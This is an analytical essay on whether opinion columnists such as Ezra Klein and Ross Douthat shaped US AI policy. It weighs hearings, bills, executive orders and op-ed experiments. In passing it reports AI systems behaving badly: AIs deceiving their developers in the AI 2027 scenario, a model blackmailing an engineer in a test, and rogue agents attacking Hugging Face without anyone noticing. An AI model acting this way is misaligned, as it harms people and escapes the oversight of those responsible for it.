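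Douthat's 2025 interview did carry information from the government to the AI safety community. Until then, the community had little idea whether anyone so senior was paying attention, and it learned from the interview that the vice president had read *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz called this news a surprise "in a good way".

### The question about a pause

Douthat's last question to Vance about AI was whether the American government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He said Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI if the United States paused and China did not. He also said the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped Pope Leo would provide it.

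Vance's answer offers some encouragement to anyone who wanted *AI 2027* to change minds. In Paris that February, he had suggested that caution gets in the way of opportunity. Three months later he could have dismissed the question, but he admitted that he didn't know whether his government could stop if it had to. *AI 2027* did not give him the idea of a contest with China, since American officials had treated new technologies that way for more than a decade before it appeared. His worry about China is reasonable. Anyone who proposes a pause has to say what happens if other countries carry on, and Kokotajlo's group has since published a proposal that tries to do so.

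On the gloomier reading, Vance answered a question about AI escaping human control by talking about China. A policymaker who thinks the choice is between pausing and losing to China will almost always choose not to pause. *AI 2027* may even have encouraged him, because a race with a Chinese company drives much of its plot, and a hurried reader could finish it more afraid of China than of AI. Yet in the scenario's worse ending, the government hands the AIs so much power because it fears China. Vance named the same fear as a reason a pause might be impossible. He may have missed the scenario's point, or understood it and seen no way out.

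It is hard to know how much the paper had to do with any of this, because China is such a familiar argument in Washington that an official who had never heard of Kokotajlo could have given Vance's answer. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an "open secret" that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

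Both readings also rely on words that Douthat introduced. He proposed the pause, and his question mentioned an arms race before Vance did. Vance was answering a friend, so "I don't know" was polite, and it committed him to nothing. The rest of the conversation supports the gloomier reading. Vance had just agreed that he expected fairly slow change, the opposite of what Kokotajlo predicts, and he had said nothing about AIs that deceive their developers, the story's central danger. Of the five steps of influence, he had almost certainly taken the first, exposure, and probably the second, attention, but there is little sign of belief.

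Any vice president, though, will limit what they say in public. Discussing the war with Iran in 2026, Vance told Douthat that his job was to give the president his honest opinions and then support whatever the president decided. He asked whether it would be appropriate to "whine publicly" about a decision even if he disagreed with it. If he had privately wanted the government to prepare for a pause in 2025, he would probably have sounded much the same in public.

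The policy writer Matthew Yglesias, who founded Vox with Klein and others, argues in Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* that Vance's answers to Douthat were also meant to reassure people in the technology industry who feared that anxious voters would push politicians into regulating AI. Yglesias found the answers abstract. He noted that the number of bank tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. Vance had also suggested that truck drivers would spend less time on motorways and more on local deliveries, but driverless taxis already operate in several American cities, so there is no technical barrier to automating local driving too. Mowshowitz called the comparison with earlier technologies a "zombie argument", because AI might also take the jobs that displaced workers move into.

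Yglesias did give Vance, who had read the paper, credit for engaging with AI at all. He thought Trump obviously wasn't doing so and few Democrats were.

### Klein on whom Congress listens to

Klein, who lived in Washington for 14 years, gave 80,000 Hours a more general account in 2023. He said that anyone who wants to influence policy should identify the seven or so people who matter on the issue and find out who they listen to. A policy might exist, he said, only because a subcommittee head had known a particular analyst for years. His example was Jerry Brito, whose cryptocurrency group had perhaps six to a dozen staff. When Congress began to fight about crypto, people called the group because it had been in Washington all along, building relationships. Klein also admired the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which he guessed had fewer than 200 employees but credited with an enormous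 effect on the social safety net.

If Klein is right, the size of a columnist's audience matters much less than whether the seven are in it, or whether the columnist knows them. But the figure is an experienced reporter's impression, and he was recalling small groups that succeeded. Many others with offices in Washington are never consulted.

Klein complained that his "AI risk friends" had not heard of the people working on AI policy. In the same conversation, he asked his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, whose proposals in Congress he found most interesting. Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours, had worried about AI for 10 or 15 years. He could name ideas he liked, such as requiring transparency, but no legislator. Wiblin, who lived in London, said he wasn't following American politics closely enough. The exchange is better evidence than Klein's stories about his friends because anyone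 can listen to it.

The two men disagreed about the cause. Wiblin thought people in the field had been too pessimistic about governments to bother with them, which he now considered a massive blunder. Klein suspected they enjoyed being in San Francisco with others who found AI exciting. He said that people who would devote their lives to the danger but wouldn't live in Washington to do it were "not that afraid".

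Policymakers relied on the AI companies, and Klein was talking to those companies too. Many of their top people had told him they wished an international public body would take over their work as AGI approached. He also said he was probably in touch with more AI risk people than almost any other national political columnist. He and the policymakers were therefore hearing from some of the same sources, so when their views match, it isn't clear that either got them from the other.

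Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's plan for AI legislation shows how difficult it is to trace a columnist's influence. Klein knew about the warnings to Schumer on explainability because, he said, "I've been around these conversations", which could mean that he was in the room or that he knew people who were. He did not claim to have advised Schumer, but he said that he too wanted an explainability requirement, which he had discussed in his column that April. His column and his contacts would have given him a good opportunity to influence Schumer. But Schumer could equally have got the idea from the specialists both men were talking to, or thought of it himself.

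Klein also misremembered where Schumer had announced his plan. Schumer spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, as 80,000 Hours noted in a correction, but Klein placed the speech at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown research group that people in effective altruism had funded. Klein cited that center as evidence that building institutions in Washington is effective, saying that Schumer had chosen to speak there and was clearly in touch with its staff. He made this mistake about a recent speech even though he follows politics for a living. Someone trying to recall, years later, which podcast first interested them in AI could easily make the same kind of mistake.

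Wiblin believed that by 2023 enough people were worried about AI for the field to concentrate on drafting proposals. Klein was less sure that the argument had been won. The policymakers he listened to were more afraid of slowing innovation, or of choosing the wrong rules, than of AI moving too fast, and he noted that Schumer had called his plan "SAFE Innovation". He had covered many issues where there seemed to be a consensus for action for years and nothing happened. He thought a special committee working without much publicity would in some ways be more likely to produce strong legislation than a loud public argument. If so, a columnist who draws public attention to AI could make it harder to regulate.

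Klein had also seen good ideas bypass columnists, moving from LessWrong, a forum popular with rationalists, into the white papers that circulate in Washington. Wiblin pointed out that extinction was a more prominent subject in London than in Washington. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, was meeting people who worried about it, and the head of the British government's AI taskforce shared their concern. Klein thought Britain was freer to worry about the harms because it did not expect to dominate the technology. Neither man suggested that newspapers had contributed to the difference.

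### A conservative editor on Klein's influence

Three years later, the senior editor at The American Conservative who agreed with Klein about unreliable AI also wrote that Klein is "helping to mainstream" the view that AI warrants deep anxiety and government regulation.

The editor's evidence is only half serious. He recalls that Klein argued in 2014 that men should feel afraid when they begin a sexual encounter, three years before the MeToo movement, and that in 2018 Klein excused online insults aimed at white men, two years before the riots that followed George Floyd's death. From this record, he predicts that activists will be burning down data centres in two or three years. But many articles precede every movement, and most of them did not cause it. A conservative who thinks that liberal journalists manufacture the national consensus also has a reason to exaggerate Klein's influence,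 because that view requires those journalists to be powerful.

His agreement with Klein is more persuasive than his theory about Klein. He calls the agreement an embarrassing confession, and it sets him against his magazine's executive director and some of its regular contributors. But he writes that Klein "captured well" risks that had worried him in recent months, not that Klein changed his mind. A fellow senior editor, Luke Nicastro, had also published a column on the politics of AI a couple of weeks earlier. Klein seems to have given him a good way to express something he already believed.

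Quoting Klein in a conservative magazine also had a drawback. By September 2026, many on the right were judging warnings about AI by who gave them. After Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump accused him of promoting "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. According to an Axios report that the editor cites, the White House circulated a memo depicting Amodei as the founding father of a cult of antihuman technologists.

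The editor asked conservatives to judge the danger by what OpenAI's agents had done, whatever they thought of the people raising the alarm. He wrote that if Klein turns out to be right, he does not want all the known solutions to have come from left-wingers.

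## Traces in hearings, bills and White House decisions

Officials and columnists can misremember influence or overstate it out of politeness. Hearing transcripts, bills and executive orders were made at the time, so they show what a politician cited and the order of events. They seldom show why the politician acted, so an investigator using process tracing has to compare them with the evidence that would be expected if each rival explanation were true.

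The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named several kinds of evidence. Failing a "hoop test" rules an explanation out. For example, a column published after a vote cannot have caused the vote. A "smoking gun", such as an email in which a senator tells an aide that a column changed her mind, comes close to proving an explanation, although its absence proves little. A "straw in the wind" makes an explanation only slightly more or less likely, and most of the evidence about columnists is of this kind.

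### How much one citation proves

An invented example shows roughly how much weight a citation deserves. Suppose you think there is a 0.3 probability that a column mattered to a senator's decision. If it did matter, she would cite it at a hearing with probability 0.6. If it did not, she might still cite it, because politicians like a good quotation, so give that a probability of 0.3. Then she cites it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the column mattered is now:

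(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 0.46

The citation is evidence that the column made a difference, but it is still slightly more likely that it didn't. A second citation would raise the probability that the column mattered to about 0.63 if it were independent of the first. It usually isn't, since a senator who likes a line will use it again. The senator's email to her aide might be enough to raise the probability from the original 0.3 to 0.9, which would take evidence 21 times as likely if the column mattered as if it did not.

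If she never cites the column, that is also evidence, and it lowers the probability from 0.3 to about 0.20. But Congress produces so much text that a search can easily miss a citation. If a search has only an even chance of finding a citation that exists, finding none lowers the probability only to 0.26.

### Columnists in the official record

Members of Congress sometimes cite columnists on AI. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, told Sam Altman and three other technology executives that David Brooks, then a Times columnist, had "put it the best". Brooks had written that it was "literally unknowable whether this technology is leading us to heaven or hell". Klobuchar said she wanted it to lead to heaven, and that this would require some rules. Her office put this quotation first in its press release about the hearing.

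This is a clear case of use, the fourth of the five steps of influence, but there is little reason to think that Brooks affected what Klobuchar wanted. She and John Thune, now the Republican majority leader, had already worked on an AI accountability bill in the previous Congress. Brooks was also expressing uncertainty, so he was hardly a conduit for the safety researchers' warnings. Klobuchar used him to set a tone. A few minutes later she cited a Times news story which reported that AI models were making things up more often, and she asked Altman how OpenAI checks for errors. He disagreed with the story.

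Politicians also write for the opinion pages. Klobuchar argued in the Times that states should keep their AI protections while federal standards are lacking (*State A.I. Laws Keep Us Safe. Trump’s Next Move Could Upend That*). When Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws in June 2025, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed it in The Washington Post. Policymakers can therefore use opinion pages to address each other without a researcher or columnist.

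In a long Senate speech on AI on 25 February 2026, Bernie Sanders quoted or cited Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Dario Amodei, Microsoft's head of AI, OpenAI's charter, the testing organisation METR and a Stanford paper on young workers (Congressional Record, 2026). He did not name a columnist, though he or his staff may have found some of the executives' remarks in a column. For the warning that people might lose control of AI, he cited his own conversations. Geoffrey Hinton had told him there was a real chance of it, and researchers he had recently met in California had said the companies were building the plane while flying it.

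The other documents don't cite columnists either. At a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Many members were anxious about Anthropic's announcement of a model called Mythos, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min. That September, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the Senate's leaders to demand binding safety standards. The coalition based its case on that summer's incidents with AI agents and on whistleblowers' accounts.

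None of these documents mentions Klein, Douthat, Roose or Friedman. This is only weak evidence that they had no influence, because a handful of documents is too few to show how often Congress cites anyone. Some politicians also have reasons not to cite a columnist who influenced them. A Republican persuaded by Klein, for example, would gain little by saying he got an idea from The New York Times. The chance that he would cite a column might be far below 0.6 even if it had influenced him a great deal, so the lack of a citation would be little evidence that it had not.

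### The House hearing of 25 June 2025

Six weeks after Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on competition with China. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official now at the AI Policy Network, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Members of both parties discussed AGI at length and often named their sources, but nobody mentions a newspaper columnist in the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

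Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, was the first to raise AGI, in his opening statement before any witness had spoken. He played a film clip that he introduced as a scene from *The Matrix*, and described AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He then displayed a news report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI, and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. He had prepared all this in advance, so he cannot have got it from the morning's oral testimony. But he had met Clark before, and later reminded him of a story from "a previous meeting", in which Clark had given Claude his diary entries after the birth of his child and asked it what he was leaving out.

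The members' subjects and the sources they named were as follows.

| Member | Subject | Source named |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (Democrat) | AGI escaping human control | A film, a news report, Anthropic's experiments, a meeting with Clark |
| Dunn (Republican) | An AI that blackmailed an engineer in a test | Clark's newsletter |
| Moulton (Democrat) | International limits on military AI | His own 2023 op-ed in The Boston Globe |
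| Torres (Democrat) | Electricity for the race to superintelligence | A Politico analysis |
| Tokuda (Democrat) | Superintelligence as an existential threat | Beall's testimony |
| Moran (Republican) | AI that conducts its own research | None |
| Khanna (Democrat) | Unemployment among young graduates | The economist Daron Acemoglu |

Clark reached the committee as a witness, in private meetings and through his newsletter, *Import AI*. Neal Dunn greeted him with "good to see you again". Clark told the members that Anthropic expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, even sooner than Klein had predicted in March. The members could therefore learn what people in the labs believed directly from Clark, without relying on a columnist.

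Clark was also one of Klein's sources. Klein had quoted him on electricity before the hearing and interviewed him in February 2026. When Nathaniel Moran asked Clark what the country most needed to do to win the race with China, Clark said the fundamental thing was power. Moran had met with several energy companies that morning. If Moran now worries about electricity for AI, the record would do little to show whether he got the idea from Clark, the energy companies, or a column that quoted Clark.

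Some passages resemble the columns and podcasts, but this is weak evidence of influence because the speakers could easily have picked up the same ideas and phrases elsewhere. Douthat had brought up *The Matrix* with Kokotajlo, but the film is among the first things people think of when asked to picture a war with machines. Klein had told Buchanan that a few nuclear accidents led to rules that strangled the industry, and Beall made nearly the same argument to the committee. Advocates of nuclear power, though, have complained about overregulation for decades. Beall also mentioned AI's architects "talking about summoning the demon", an image that Klein used in 2023 and credited to Douthat. But Musk warned in 2014 that AI researchers were "summoning the demon", and since he has helped to found two AI companies, he fits Beall's description of an architect better than Klein does.

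Beall came closest to crediting the press. In his written statement, Beall (2025) told the committee that its members were probably numb to "countless headlines, reports, and memos" about an AI race with China, but that he was grateful for them because they had at least partly woken people up. He said a second race, towards superintelligence, gets less attention because it has no precedent. If he was right, the press had done more to set the agenda on China than on the danger that worries safety researchers.

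Politicians and journalists may also have been reacting to the same developments in AI and to one another, an explanation that fits the timing quite well. Dunn and Krishnamoorthi both questioned Clark about experiments in which AI models behaved badly, and Anthropic had released one set of results only the week before. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* connected the hearing with recent essays by Senator Chris Murphy, the former transport secretary Pete Buttigieg and the founders of Axios.

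Observers disagreed about how much the hearing had achieved. The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford called it the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Mowshowitz was pleased by several questions but thought most of the talk was ritual about beating China. Some members were frightened by AI, but in the same week, as Transformer noted, Congress seemed ready to stop states from regulating it for ten years. That provision would have blocked the only laws likely to restrain AI. The Senate soon removed it, after opposition from governors and several Republican senators.

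### The RAISE Act

State Assembly member Alex Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires frontier labs to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose safety breaches. Klein interviewed him on 21 April 2026 for The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* and introduced the act as a law Bores had already passed. The interview fails the simplest hoop test because it came too late to help the bill through the legislature. Passing the act helped make Bores an interesting guest, so in this case a policymaker's work influenced a columnist.

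Klein discussed requirements for audits and better security in April 2023, early enough that a legislator drafting an AI bill could have read him. But the researchers whose ideas he was reporting had published them too, and Bores was unusually well equipped to read their work himself. He has a computer science degree and spent about five years at the data company Palantir, where he led some of its work for the federal government. To give Klein some of the credit, one would want a draft, memo or message that mentions him and dates from before the bill passed.

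If the interview had any effect, it would have been on Bores's campaign for Congress, in which a super PAC called Leading the Future was attacking him. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The group's donors include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, although some of its advertisements condemned Bores for having worked at Palantir. Klein told his audience that the group was really trying to stop anyone from legislating on AI. Bores said its backers wanted to beat him so badly that other politicians would avoid the issue.

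Bores lost. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that an arm of Leading the Future spent millions against him, while a rival group in a network that Anthropic helps fund spent money to support him. The interview may have narrowed his loss, but a sympathetic hour and a half with Klein was not enough to elect a candidate in Manhattan, where one would expect Klein to have many listeners.

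### The White House after Mythos

In July 2025 President Trump called AI "a beautiful baby" and warned against stopping it with foolish rules. By May 2026 his administration was considering an executive order that would have the government formally review new AI models before release. *How Anthropic Courted Trump* (Alberto, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on New York Times reporting, describes the change and several possible causes.

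The most important factor was Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic said could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic held it back from the public but gave access to selected partners, including the government. David Sacks, who strongly opposed regulation, had left his post as the White House's AI adviser, and worries about jobs, privacy and mental health had spread to voters in both parties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received briefings on the planned order.

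Columnists add little to this explanation, because officials could deal with the companies directly and some could examine the model. The final order also looks like a response to Mythos. It has the National Security Agency decide, through classified tests, which models are powerful enough to be covered, and participating developers give the government access 30 days before release. If columns about AGI and unemployment had driven the change, the order might have addressed those subjects. This is not conclusive, since Roose had recommended stronger cyberdefences a year earlier and Klein had discussed them with Buchanan, though the National Security Agency already knew about hacking.

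Sacks's departure helps to explain the timing. Vance had read *AI 2027* by May 2025, yet the administration kept its hands-off approach to the industry for another year. The idea of testing models was available throughout. Buchanan had discussed the government's voluntary tests on Klein's podcast, but Trump's officials could have learned about them from within their own government, which ran the programme. In Kingdon's terms, the policy was already available when Mythos supplied the problem and Sacks's departure changed the politics.

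News coverage may have changed the order. After the Times described the plan as a stark reversal, Trump postponed signing it, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of it, and the review became voluntary. Alberto suspects that Trump disliked being called a regulator. The sequence of events fits that theory, but it also fits Trump's own explanation, and companies or advisers could have asked for the change. If Alberto is right, the newspaper's clearest effect on the order was to weaken it, through its reporters rather than its columnists.

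Alberto sees the affair as a triumph for Anthropic, which has long called for government oversight and now has rules that resemble its own practices. He thinks the voluntary review will work much like a compulsory one, because customers and investors will distrust any lab that stays out. His view has some merit, but it fits awkwardly with the fact that the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Anthropic was suing the administration. He says the quarrel was staged, like professional wrestling. A simpler explanation is that officials disliked Anthropic but were still alarmed by its model.

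### Congress in the summer of 2026

Between July and September 2026, members of Congress introduced or announced a series of AI safety bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes most of them. Many possible causes were present at once, so the order of events is important:

- July: Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduce the Frontier Act. It would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend work that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".
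- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack on its systems.
- 23 July: Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make companies keep a way to shut their systems down.
- 18 August: Klein releases his interview with Helen Toner about the attack.
- 3 September: Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a plan to ban superintelligence.
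- 9 September: Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announce the Stop Rogue AI Act. In the same week, Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic.
- 11 September: The Times publishes an opinion piece that considers a global ban on AI research.
- 12 September: Amodei calls for slower development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk agree with him.
- 14 September: Trump calls the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

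The Hugging Face attack left the clearest trace. Gottheimer and Lawler cited it as an example of what AI agents can do without anyone noticing. The Kill Switch Act came a week after the disclosure, which is a short time to write a bill and find a sponsor in the other party. Lieu was already active on AI in 2023, and Moran had told the June 2025 hearing that AI might solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control". The attack probably gave Lieu and Moran an opportunity to act on concerns they already had.

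Coxon's resignation intensified the debate but cannot have started the Senate's negotiations. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. The next day, Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described a fairly detailed proposal that Thune, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were negotiating. It would give developers a duty to design products that prevent catastrophic risks, and let companies go to court if the government blocked a model. Senators do not usually work out such details in a couple of days, and Thune and Klobuchar had worked together on AI since the previous Congress.

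Other senators had been involved for even longer. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed in mid-September for a vote on their own AI bill. Both had attended a hearing in July 2023 at which Yoshua Bengio, Amodei and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing on Principles for AI Regulation*. Klobuchar also attended. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists an item from the previous day's Wall Street Journal among its contents, so newspapers had some place in the proceedings. But these senators had heard the warnings directly from some of the best-known people who give them, three years before the 2026 bills.

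Election money came from both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which supports regulation, while Leading the Future opposed candidates such as Bores. According to The New Republic, Leading the Future's Democratic arm also endorsed two of the bills' sponsors, Gottheimer and Frontier Act co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam, but gave neither of them financial support. Critics of the Frontier Act say it would override state laws, which Public First Action wants to protect unless adequate federal rules replace them. The money may therefore have influenced the bills' contents more than whether they were written.

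Public opinion helps explain why both parties moved together shortly before the midterm elections. In one poll, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and data centres had become an issue in races across the country. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) links a further bill, from three Democratic senators led by Mark Warner, to voters' anxiety and executives' warnings about rogue agents.

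Columnists' influence on these bills is harder to trace. Klein's interview with Toner came too late to affect either of the July bills. It could have affected the September ones, but Klein was discussing the same attack that Gottheimer and Lawler cited. A bill prompted by the same event as a podcast will tend to come out later and share its subject, even if the bill's sponsors never listened to it.

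The Times opinion piece of 11 September allows a more precise test because it made specific proposals. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, discussed three: a global ban on AI research, which the piece itself said would have ruinous side effects; investigators like those who study air crashes; and a public register of training runs. None of these appears in Reuters' account of the Senate proposal. The plan by Sanders and Casar resembles a ban, but they announced it eight days before the piece came out. Butterick, a lawyer suing several AI companies, also doubted that the proposals would work. He argued that crash investigators improve air safety partly because a separate regulator can impose rules, and that AI has no such regulator.

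Some opponents of regulation allege that the events of September were coordinated. Coordinated or not, they had not produced a law by the end of the month. The House was due to sit for only one more week before the elections, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, said that legislation could not be rushed. Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the elections. An attack by rogue agents, a resignation that tens of millions of people read about, pleas from the industry's own leaders and a sympathetic public had together led only to a stalled negotiation in Congress, so a podcast is unlikely to have done more.

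### Two guest essays from 2023

Two guest essays from the spring of 2023 had very different sequels.

On 29 March 2023, Time published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A week earlier, an open letter had asked AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months, and Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. He wrote that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

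The next day, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about Yudkowsky's prediction at a televised briefing. There was some laughter, and she replied by describing the administration's existing work on AI. The prediction made the essay easy to quote, but it may also have made it easy to laugh at. The exchange proves that the essay reached the White House within a day, which few essays do. But a reporter raised it, and he had an obvious interest in asking an awkward question. Jean-Pierre's answer does not suggest that anyone in the administration had taken up the argument.

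In April, the Financial Times published Ian Hogarth's essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Hogarth, who invested in AI companies and co-wrote the annual *State of AI Report*, argued that a few labs were racing towards a technology they did not understand, with too little oversight. In June, the British government chose him to lead its new AI taskforce. He was the official whose concern about extinction Wiblin mentioned to Klein that year.

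An appointment is a decision, the fifth step of influence, so Hogarth's essay looks far more successful than Yudkowsky's. But the government might well have chosen him to run the taskforce even if he had never written for the Financial Times, because he knew the industry, had founded a company and had followed AI research for years. Ministers at least learned from the essay what he thought, and were not put off. A message from a minister or adviser who had read the essay and suggested Hogarth because of it would show that it influenced the appointment.

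The comparison cannot show whether governments respond better to a moderate message or to a respectable messenger, because Hogarth offered both, and to a country that was already more receptive. His essay may have had the greater effect even though Yudkowsky's left the more visible trace in an official record, so counting mentions at government briefings could rank them in the wrong order.

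## Experiments and surveys on opinion writing and policymakers

No published study appears to have measured how columns about AI affect policymakers. An ideal study would choose at random which officials read Klein or Douthat and then track the officials' decisions for months, but officials have little reason to take part. This section therefore relies on general research on opinion writing, news and politicians. Most of that research tests only one or two of the five steps of influence (exposure, attention, belief, use and decision), usually on people who hold no office.

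### Getting a legislator's attention

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) comes closest to the question because it tested real legislators and its subject was AI. Working with an AI think tank, Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story about AI, some contained expert information, and the control emails described only the think tank's background. They then measured engagement, such as whether anyone in the office clicked through to further material or signed up for a webinar.

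Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so the number of extra responses depends on how many offices would have responded anyway. If five offices in a hundred respond to a control email, for example, between six and seven would respond to one with a story.

State legislative offices of both parties engaged as much with emails about the ethics of AI as with emails about economic competition, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Engagement was higher in states with less experience of AI and in states with more professional legislatures, which usually have more staff.

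Columnists rely heavily on comparisons and anecdotes, so they can take mild encouragement from Schiff and Schiff's results, which suggest that stories get a legislator's attention at least as well as expertise does. But a click shows only attention, which is the second step. The experiment also relied on unsolicited emails from a think tank. A busy office can easily delete these, and members of Congress receive far more of them than state legislators do.

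In a 2018 paper, the Belgian political scientist Julie Sevenans tested whether politicians pay more attention to information when it appears in the news. She surveyed 410 politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, presenting them with pieces of information and varying whether each had appeared in the news or arrived in a personal email. The politicians paid more attention to information from the news, even when the content was identical. A likely reason is that journalists, voters and rival politicians see the news too, and may soon ask about it.

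Sevenans relied on politicians' own accounts of how they would react to hypothetical situations, and she did not test columnists. Still, her finding suggests that a columnist's help could be useful even to a safety researcher who can already contact a senator directly.

### Whether op-eds change minds

*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) provides the best evidence on belief, the third step. The researchers recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site where people do small online tasks for pay. Each person read one of five real op-eds, or nothing, and then answered questions about all five subjects. The researchers repeated the questions ten and thirty days later.

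The researchers repeated the experiment on people they called elites. They emailed 32,498 people who worked in or around politics and policy, and 2,181 (about 7 percent) took part. They expected a smaller sample, so they used only four of the op-eds.

All five op-eds argued for libertarian positions. The table below shows how far each one moved its readers towards the author's view on a seven-point scale, compared with people who had read nothing.

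| The op-ed's argument | General public | Elites |
|---|---|---|
| Users, not taxpayers, should fund railways and roads | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Alarm about climate change is exaggerated | 0.43 | Not tested |
| A flat tax should replace the tax code | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Veterans should get vouchers for private health insurance | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Wall Street does useful work | 0.92 | 0.79 |

These are large effects for a few minutes' reading. All four op-eds had a clear effect on the general public, and three had a clear effect on the elites. Coppock and colleagues also combined several questions on each subject into a single score. On that score, the public moved by an average of 0.52 standard deviations and the elites by 0.28, a little over half as far, according to *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which corrects some slips in the article. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's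 answers vary.)

The op-eds hardly affected opinions on other subjects. People who read the one about Wall Street, for example, did not become more libertarian about railways. This suggests that readers were responding to the particular argument, rather than becoming more libertarian in general or guessing what the researchers wanted. Republicans and Democrats both moved toward the author's view, although among the general public Republicans moved further, by an average of 0.88 points compared with 0.58 for Democrats.

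The op-ed on veterans was one of the exceptions. It barely changed elites' confidence in the Department of Veterans Affairs, even though they spent about half a minute longer on it than the public did. The elites may have already known the arguments, since the department's failings had been in the news. Coppock and colleagues had predicted that elites would be harder to persuade for this kind of reason. If they are right, a column on AI would affect an aide newly assigned to the subject much more than one who has followed it for years. Many more aides were new to the subject in 2023 than are now.

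About half of the effect had faded after ten days. Among the general public, most of the rest remained after thirty. Coppock and colleagues suggest that an op-ed has a short-lived effect by bringing certain considerations to mind and a lasting one by giving people information. The elites answered only one follow-up survey, after ten days, so the experiment does not show whether the effect on them lasted a month.

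### From op-ed readers to congressional staff

These results are less relevant to Congress than the word "elites" suggests. Only 79 of the 2,181 elites worked on Capitol Hill, according to Coppock and colleagues' online appendix (2016). About a quarter worked for trade associations and a fifth were academics. The 79 staffers were also divided among five groups, and about 16 per group is far too few to show whether op-eds persuade congressional staff.

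The experiment also gave participants the op-ed to read, whereas in ordinary life people can skip op-eds and are most likely to skip those they expect to dislike. Coppock and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may therefore be an upper bound.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, paid the participants and employed two of the three researchers. Its staff also wrote most of the op-eds. Cato agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found, and they registered most of their analysis beforehand, so there is no particular reason to distrust the numbers. But Cato produced 944 op-eds in 2015, so it had an interest in finding that op-eds work.

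Even if the effects are as large outside the experiment, one op-ed does very little to public opinion. Coppock and colleagues estimate that a successful one reaches about 0.2 percent of American adults. If a tenth of them change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points, too little for pollsters to detect or politicians to notice. They also estimate that changing a mind costs between 50 cents and 3 dollars. That is cheap, but some readers matter more than others, and an organisation that wants a law would pay thousands of dollars to change the mind of the right committee chair.

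These op-eds were more like guest essays than columns. Think-tank scholars wrote four of them, and Senator Rand Paul wrote the fifth. Nobody has tested how readers respond when a columnist writes about one subject for years. Repetition could persuade people who resisted the first column. But Klein's regular readers may have already adopted his view of AI, in which case another column would change few of their minds.

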